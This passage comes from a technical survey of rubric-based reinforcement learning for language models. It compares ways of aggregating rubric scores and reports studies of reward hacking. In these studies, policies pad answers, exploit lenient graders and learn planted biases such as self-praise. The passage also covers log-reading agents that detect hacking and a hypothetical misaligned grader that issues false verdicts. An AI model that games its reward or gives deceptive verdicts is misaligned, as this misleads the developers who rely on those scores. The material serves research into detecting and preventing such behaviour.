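The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician-written items for that conversation. One of those items rules out an emergency referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care, which means appropriateness partly measures concision.

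No clinicians judged these answers. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same 34 items, its macro-F1 was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. The gap was larger on items about complex responses (0.45 compared with 0.57). Two other graders also gave the trained policy lower appropriateness scores, but they disagreed about the size of the drop:

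| Grader | Untrained model | Trained on a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training grader and may miss the same flaws. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%.

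### Other possible explanations

The researchers then kept the weighted sum and changed other parts of the training. The KL penalty in the table, which the main experiment left out, penalizes the model for drifting from the original model.

| Training with a weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
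| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Critical items weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| One added item about relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't show what would have happened at the original length.

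The strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed about two-thirds of the gain in coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning.

Bad data doesn't seem to be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's example responses raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the untrained model. Each example was the best of six samples by rubric score, so the rubrics were evidently good enough to choose among a few normal answers. That is a much less demanding use of them than 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

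Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical items, set those of formatting and duplicate items to zero, and gave needless tests a negative weight. But the policy could still make up for failing roughly one critical item by satisfying three ordinary ones.

The last row complicates the researchers' claim that the collapse persists unless the aggregation changes. When they added a heavily weighted item for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user, appropriateness rose by 8.2 points, even though the scores were still summed. They don't count this item as part of their remedy because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' items. The gain still suggests that the original rubrics were missing something important.

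### Paying only for complete groups

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts a rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the response meets every item in it. If qᵢ is 1 when the response complies with item i and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

R = (W₁Q₁ + W₂Q₂ + … + W_K Q_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

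Here Q is the product of all the q values in a group, and W is the sum of the group's weights, ignoring minus signs. For an item that describes bad behavior, complying means avoiding that behavior.

This changes what the policy gains from each item. If a group has n items and the policy meets them independently, its expected contribution is

(W_k / W_total) · p₁p₂…pₙ

Increasing p₁ by a small amount therefore raises the expected reward at the rate

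(W_k / W_total) · p₂p₃…pₙ

Under the plain sum, the rate is w₁/W_total, whatever the other probabilities are. Suppose there are 32 equally weighted items in four groups of eight. The sum gives every item a rate of 1/32, or about 0.031. With grouping, an item's rate is about 0.002 if the policy meets each of the other seven items in its group half the time, and 0.12 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Meeting one item therefore earns almost nothing when the response does poorly on the rest of the group, but a lot when that item is the only one missing.

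Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each of ProRubric's groups as a short paragraph. The grader gives each paragraph one verdict, so ProRubric doesn't multiply separate verdicts. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that fails the phase however good the rest is, such as delaying urgent care. The grader therefore takes over some of the weighing within each phase. Joining several requirements also brings back the problems with "and" items.

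### A sound answer can lose

Suppose a rubric for sudden chest pain has three phases with two equally weighted items each.

| Phase | Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible dangers | Names the dangerous causes | yes | yes | yes |
| | Lists other warning signs | yes | yes | no |
| Tests | Describes the examination | yes | yes | yes |
| | Describes the likely scans | yes | yes | no |
| Next step | Tells the user to go to an emergency room | no | no | yes |
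| | Says what to tell the doctor | yes | no | yes |
| **Sum** | | 5/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| **Grouped** | | 4/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |

Response A misses only the triage decision and scores 5/6 without grouping. Grouping lowers its score to 4/6 by removing the point it got for saying what to tell a doctor without telling the user to see one. Response B leaves out the whole last phase and scores 4/6 either way.

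C is the answer most people with chest pain would need, because it sends them to the emergency room. It omits two less urgent details, so under grouping it loses credit for both phases in which they occur. C trails A by one point under the sum and by two under grouping.

Whoever chose the groups decided that naming dangerous causes is worth nothing without a list of warning signs. A list of six equal weights doesn't show that value judgment.

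The study's own example raises the same concern. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns a rubric of 32 items into four groups. The emergency group fails if the response doesn't recommend urgent evaluation or doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that tells the user to go to the emergency room now but doesn't mention food or drink gets no credit for that group. Since the group holds only 59 of the 233 points, an answer that never mentions urgent care can still score 174/233, or 0.75, from the other three groups.

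### How much grouping helped

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how much each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
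| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the score, so differences of about a point may be noise. Under the sum, an answer's score rises when it drops its key recommendation and mentions one more relevant term. Grouping removes the gain from the extra term, and ProRubric penalizes the needless test. But deleting the key recommendation doesn't lower any of the rewards much. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that recommendation, so deleting it couldn't lower their score for that group.

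The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the items:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
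| ProRubric with one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points compared with the sum, and it also raised coverage. Grouping the original wording recovered 8.9 points, about a third of what the policy had lost. Strict all-or-nothing groups don't seem to be essential, since partial credit and implicit aggregation (the overall rating in the table) worked about as well. With only one group, all eight responses to a prompt got identical rewards about two-thirds of the time, so GRPO had no difference to reinforce in those cases.

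The appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Because ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, a policy can still raise its reward by adding material in another phase, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of the pairs it decided. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 gave a better balance, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5.

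In medicine, fine-tuning on good examples had the highest appropriateness (66.3) and nearly tied with ProRubric on the ordinary HealthBench score. However, it lowered the 4B model's score on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left that score unchanged.

Compensation did less damage in other fields. On a separate set of four general items about relevance and focus, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four fields. It scored slightly lower than the sum (61.1 compared with 62.9) on ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, presumably because each additional fact is useful there.

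### Vetoes and ceilings

A veto cancels the whole reward if a response fails a particular item. *CARE* (2026) writes this as

R_veto = R · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₘ

where each s is 1 if the response passes a veto item and 0 if it doesn't. In the chest-pain example, a veto on the triage decision gives A and B zero and leaves C with 4/6. The sum and the grouped score both put A ahead of C, so this is the first rule to rank the three responses sensibly.

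Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used vetoes against reward hacking. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and found that the policy had learned to praise the user's question or its own answer. In later training, a response that did either got zero reward, whatever its other merits. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

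Their policy, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved its average score from 65.3 to 70.5 on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but its IFEval score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) independently tested the released model and also found gains on open-ended tasks and losses on IFEval. These results reflect the whole training method, including its data and schedule, so they don't show how much the vetoes contributed.

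With a veto, nothing can make up for a certain failure, and every vetoed response gets the same reward, however good or bad the rest of it is. Under the rule against praise, a correct diagnosis that opens with "Great question" gets the same reward as a dangerously wrong one. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, also applies its veto to the reward for the final answer, so a correct answer earns nothing if the response makes one of the listed mistakes along the way.

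Vetoes also magnify the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails a good response on 5% of veto items, and its errors are independent, five vetoes would give zero reward to 23% of good responses. If all the responses to a prompt fail a veto, they all get zero, so GRPO can't favor the least bad one.

Huang and colleagues also list saturation, which reduces or removes the reward for improving a quality beyond some threshold. They give no formula, but a simple version caps each score. Suppose one essay gets 10 for style and 3 for insight, and another gets 6 for each. The first wins by 13 to 12 if the scores are added, but loses by 10 to 12 if each score is capped at 7. Both rules weight style and insight equally, but the cap adds the judgment that a balanced essay is better than a stylish but shallow one. They also mention bonuses or penalties for particular pairs of qualities, and a rule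 that stretches the differences between high scores, which favors excellence and so has the opposite effect to the cap.

### Credit that depends on another item

Some items deserve credit only if the response also meets another one. Citing evidence is worth less if the facts are wrong, and a missing medical disclaimer matters only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces an item's score when the item it depends on is probably unmet:

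q = p · [u + (1 − u)λ]

Here p is the grader's probability for the item, and u is the probability that the response meets the item on which the first one depends. λ is the share of the score that remains if that second item fails. GEAR sets λ to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an item that doesn't apply without the other. If an item depends on several others, GEAR multiplies by one such bracket for each.

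Suppose the grader scores a response 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy. With a strong dependency, the evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. With a weak one, it falls to 0.58.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tests. Strict gating uses the same dependencies but removes all of an item's credit when the item it depends on fails. In the rewritten version, each item's text states its own conditions.

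| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Rewritten items, weighted sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because it removed too much legitimate credit. In 300 human-labeled cases, it kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved for dependent items, while GEAR kept 65%. On the medical test, random dependencies scored slightly below the plain sum, so GEAR's gains don't come merely from reducing scores.

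These tests mostly measured how well answers met rubrics of the kind used in training, which is closer to coverage than to appropriateness. In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from training on the sum in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medicine was right. It is therefore unclear whether GEAR would prevent the fall in appropriateness that the other study found.

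GEAR also lets unrelated items compensate for one another. In the chest-pain example, suppose the item about what to tell the doctor depends strongly on the triage decision. A's score falls from 5/6 to 4.2/6, or 0.70, which still beats C's 0.67. If the other five items all depended strongly on the triage decision, A's score would drop to 0.17, which is almost a veto.

Choosing the dependencies and the λ values therefore also means setting priorities. A λ of 0.6 means that good use of evidence keeps more than half its worth when the facts are wrong. In these experiments, the researchers set the three λ values, while a small language model, Qwen3-8B, chose the dependencies. Human reviewers accepted 92% of the 180 dependencies they checked, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

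### Counting only who did better

Fan and colleagues describe another approach, RLVR², which keeps only the order of the responses on each item and ignores the size of the scores. It turns each order into numerical utilities with the Bradley-Terry model, then combines them across items. RLVR² therefore discards confidence altogether, whereas clipping only limits the influence of a very confident verdict.

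Suppose a grader gives response A 0.95 for safety and 0.60 for style, and gives response B 0.10 and 0.65. Adding the scores puts A far ahead, 1.55 to 0.75. If only the order counts, each response ranks first on one item and they tie. Ignoring the size of the gaps may be a good decision if the grader's numbers are mostly noise, but it treats a large gap in safety the same as a small gap in style. Giving safety twice the weight would put A ahead again, but by the same margin whether B's safety score was 0.10 or 0.94.

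## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a rubric?

Grouping items, adding vetoes and reducing credit change how verdicts become a score, but they don't help much if the verdicts are wrong and the grader gives credit that the response hasn't earned. They also don't help much if the rubric has no item for something that matters, because the grader can then apply every item correctly and still give a bad answer a high score.

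Grading mistakes and gaps in the rubric exist before training, but training makes them worse. GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, including those that scored well because of a mistake or gap. After hundreds of steps, much of what the policy writes may depend on these flaws. This is reward hacking, in which the training score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

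### Checking the training grader against a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, measures the two problems separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub's rubrics, using about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. They trained it twice in each field, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

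A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, then judged the responses on the same items. Since the panel and the training grader used identical rubrics and weights, any gap between their scores must come from their verdicts.

To choose the two training graders, the researchers compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The graders and the panel judged the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each field. Figures are shares of all verdicts.

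| Grader | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Credits wrongly: medicine | Credits wrongly: science | Denies wrongly: medicine | Denies wrongly: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
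| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every grader was too generous more often than too strict. In about a fifth of its science verdicts, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel would have refused. Gunjal and colleagues used this model as their main grader.

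The panel can be wrong too. The researchers compared each panel member and both training graders with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field. The panel members had a macro-F1 between 79.4 and 81.3. The stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was about as accurate, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two graders led to very different results in training, even though their scores differed by only 4 to 6 points.

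### How much of the new credit is undeserved?

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and found the items that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted items between two checkpoints and every member of the panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes items the policy already had credit for, so it measures only what the latest round of training added.

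| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies did no better. With the weak grader in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise because real improvement slows, even if the policy is collecting undeserved credit no faster than before. If one period adds 60 deserved credits and 40 undeserved ones, the rate is 40%. If a later period adds 20 deserved and 40 undeserved, the rate is 67%.

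With the weak grader in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450 as the answers got worse, while the training grader's score kept rising. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then stayed almost flat.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the medical policy rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by the end. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but the published scores work out to about 19%. With the strong grader, the policy peaked at 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Even with the weak grader, the policy finished above its starting score, but HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it can miss some of the same problems as the training rubrics.

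### What graders credit by mistake

The four training runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited an item and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 explained each mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The item asks for the cause of a symptom and its treatment. The response gives only the cause. |
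| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The item asks why a test is needed. The response recommends the test without a reason. |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The item asks for the maximum daily dose. The response says to be careful with the dose. |

Nearly all mistakes of the first kind involved items that join two requirements, which made up 32.9% of all cases. The grader made these mistakes even though its prompt explicitly told it to fail an item if any part was missing.

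The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers take this consistency as a sign of basic limits in rubric grading. But both graders read the same items, so the proportions may partly reflect how the items were written. Splitting compound items might remove many of the mistakes in the first row.

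### The rubric can favor the worse answer

To look for the second problem, the researchers compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

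Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to being free of errors or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of content items the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and avoidance items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which take one sentence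 to add. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Rubrics can favor rewards over penalties partly because it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could be misleading or padded. A poor grader can also lead to gaps in the rubric. Li and colleagues dropped penalties from RubricHub because they thought the grader judged them too inaccurately.

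The evidence against the trained policy is weaker than it looks from the percentages. No people compared the answers. The panel had no rubric for each question, but it was told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Five or more false claims earned the lowest rating for correctness, so an answer with three times as many claims would do worse even if the same share of them were false. In a separate analysis of the same training, satisfying more of the "contain" items was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher share of false claims. The trained policy may have been no less accurate per claim, just far more long-winded.

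The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to errors and things to avoid. On 33% of prompts, excluding ties, the trained policy scored higher under the rubric, but the panel judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive models at every checkpoint is often impractical, so the researchers also looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. Then they measured how probable the policy found those same responses with and without the rubric in its prompt:

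Δ = average of [ℓ(response, without rubric) − ℓ(response, with rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the policy assigns to each token. If ℓ is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, Δ is −0.3. The researchers call Δ the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

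In each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak grader it was no help in deciding when to stop training.

Stopping at the right moment gained little in these runs. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point score, and stopping when the weak grader's score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81. A developer would also need a good rubric, because the gap compares the policy with a version of itself that can read the rubric, and so can't reveal that the rubric rewards padding.

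In the same experiment, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when it had the rubric in its prompt. Training with the weak grader never raised the policy's score above 0.38 without the rubric in its prompt.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

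training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second grader finds a particular feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a fixed format, blessing phrases and self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the bonus grew while the rubric score stalled or fell.

Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit blessing phrases in the instruction task or the fixed format in the health task, probably because it rarely produced them there, so GRPO had little to reinforce.

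The researchers counted hacking as having started once the bonus contributed a minimum amount to the average reward and the feature appeared in a minimum share of high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the most common starting point. The last column shows the trained policy's score on IFBench for instructions and on HealthBench for health.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step | Test score |
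|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad responses. Policies generally found a bias later when the ratio was lower. This makes sense, because ordinary training for quality pushes the policy away from features common in bad responses. However, this pattern comes from only six runs.

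Training without any planted bias raised the score on IFBench from 31.7 to 33.3 and on HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4. Every planted bias therefore lowered performance, and self-praise lowered it the most, although it appeared last. General tests graded by a language model revealed the damage poorly. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned to praise itself in the instruction task scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a planted bias.

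Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs and looks for the step where hacking began. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version found hacking in all six runs, was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps, and cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that checked 16 evenly spaced points one by one missed hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

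These were fairly easy cases because each run had one bias with a visible surface pattern, and the bonus was large for a score that otherwise runs from 0 to 1. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Paying for a stronger grader

The most direct remedy for wrong verdicts is a more accurate grader. In the Scale AI study, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, where the fall was smaller, the policy trained with the stronger grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

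One would expect this if the strong grader fixed most of the wrong verdicts but left the gaps in the rubric. The strong grader also costs more for every response in every training step, which the researchers give as one reason cheap, weak graders are still common.

### Dropping items at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the cheap grader but make its mistakes harder for the policy to rely on. At each training step, they remove a random share of each rubric's items, always keeping at least three, and score the policy on the rest. They use the same reduced rubric for all responses to a prompt, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics.

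When rubric items are dropped at random, each one still counts roughly in proportion to its weight over many steps, but the reward is less steady for a response whose lead depends on few items. Suppose response A is ahead of its group only on one item of weight 4, and response B is ahead on four items of weight 1. Both lead by 4 under the full rubric. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, A loses its whole lead half the time, while B does so only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies a single item therefore earns a less reliable reward than a response that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

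One study trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the models on tests with different rubrics: HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model trained without dropout, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini on the same test kept rising to 72%.

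The table gives Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the peak.

| Policy size | Test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

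Dropout never lowered these averages, and in science it raised them by 2 to 7 points. The medical gains are less certain. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout settings, the 4B medical policy with 50% of the rubric items dropped. The second run scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the first, and was no better than training without dropout. For the 8B medical policy, dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained.

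Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8 respectively. Stopping near the peak without dropout would have produced a much better policy than continuing to train with dropout, which averaged 57.4 later on. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

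Near-duplicate items make random dropping less effective. If three items check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping items with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, again for the 4B medical policy, depends on the runs compared: grouping scored 2.8 points higher than dropping items separately in the later pair of runs, but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair.

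Random dropping also removes important items temporarily, so a safety item would go unrewarded in about half of all steps. The researchers haven't tested a version that protects chosen items. Dropout also can't add an item that the rubric never had.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A missing item is easier to notice once someone has written a bad answer that gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team, have language models search for such answers before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model has written from the question alone and then repeats these steps:

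1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every item but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The grader checks that the answer really passes every item.
3. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails an item and a reviewer approves the new wording.

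In one of the paper's examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair process adds an item for the location. The repair process runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The original rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. On one benchmark the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on average, so most of the improvement came from better wording or a better choice of items. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out an actual answer.

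The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods, often by a narrow margin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best alternative.

These results show that the rubrics are better, but not that they resist reward hacking. The researchers didn't track a policy's true quality over a long training run, which the dropout study did, and they call their own evidence on hacking indirect. The same model, by default Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a flaw it can't recognize will survive every round.

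### Adding items as the policy changes

Nobody can foresee every habit that a policy will pick up, so some methods revise the rubric during training. In online rubric elicitation, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare the policy's current responses with reference responses and derive new rubric items from the differences. If the policy starts to open every answer with a long summary, the comparison can produce an item about getting to the point. DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports, also learned from rubrics that changed during training. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of using negative constraints, which penalize unwanted behavior, to reduce reward hacking.

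Of these remedies, only updating the rubric responds to what a particular policy actually does. But as the RubricArmor paper points out, an update can address only behavior that has already appeared, and by then training may have reinforced that behavior for many steps. Updates during training can be combined with an attack on the rubric beforehand.

New rubric items still need weights and accurate verdicts. If the grader is bad at recognizing padding, an item against padding will mostly add noise. Changing the rubric also makes the training score hard to interpret, because the score may drop either because the policy got worse or because the rubric got harder to satisfy. To tell the difference, developers would need to keep a fixed set of prompts and items outside training.

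## What can people check if the grader cannot be trusted?

Even if a rubric is rewritten during training, the grader still supplies every verdict, and it can be wrong for several reasons. It may not know enough about the subject, such as medicine, or it may have a bias, such as a preference for answers from models like itself. In the worst case it is misaligned: it pursues aims its developers didn't intend and gives false verdicts whenever doing so serves those aims. People's options for dealing with this depend on how much of the score they can see and change.

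### Who controls which part

The last column of the table lists only changes that don't require retraining the grader or reward model. A policy trained on the old score would still need more training, except with SteerLM.

| Design | Who writes the items | Who answers them | Who sets the weights | What people can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Researchers, from a written policy | A prompted language model | A fit to rankings that follow from the written policy | Inspect every probability and weight; change propositions, prompts or weights |
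| Rubrics, explicit aggregation | Experts or a language model | A prompted language model | Experts, developers or the model that writes the rubric | Inspect every verdict and recompute the score; change items, weights or the formula |
| Rubrics, implicit aggregation | Experts or a language model | A prompted language model, within one overall rating | The grader, guided by labels | Inspect the items and the overall rating; change items or labels, with uncertain effect |
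| ArmoRM | Designers of eight rating datasets | A linear layer on a reward model | A small network fitted to preference data | Inspect 19 ratings and their weights; override the weights |
| SteerLM | Designers of a rating dataset | A model trained on human ratings | Nobody, since users set target values | Inspect the predicted ratings; change the requested values |

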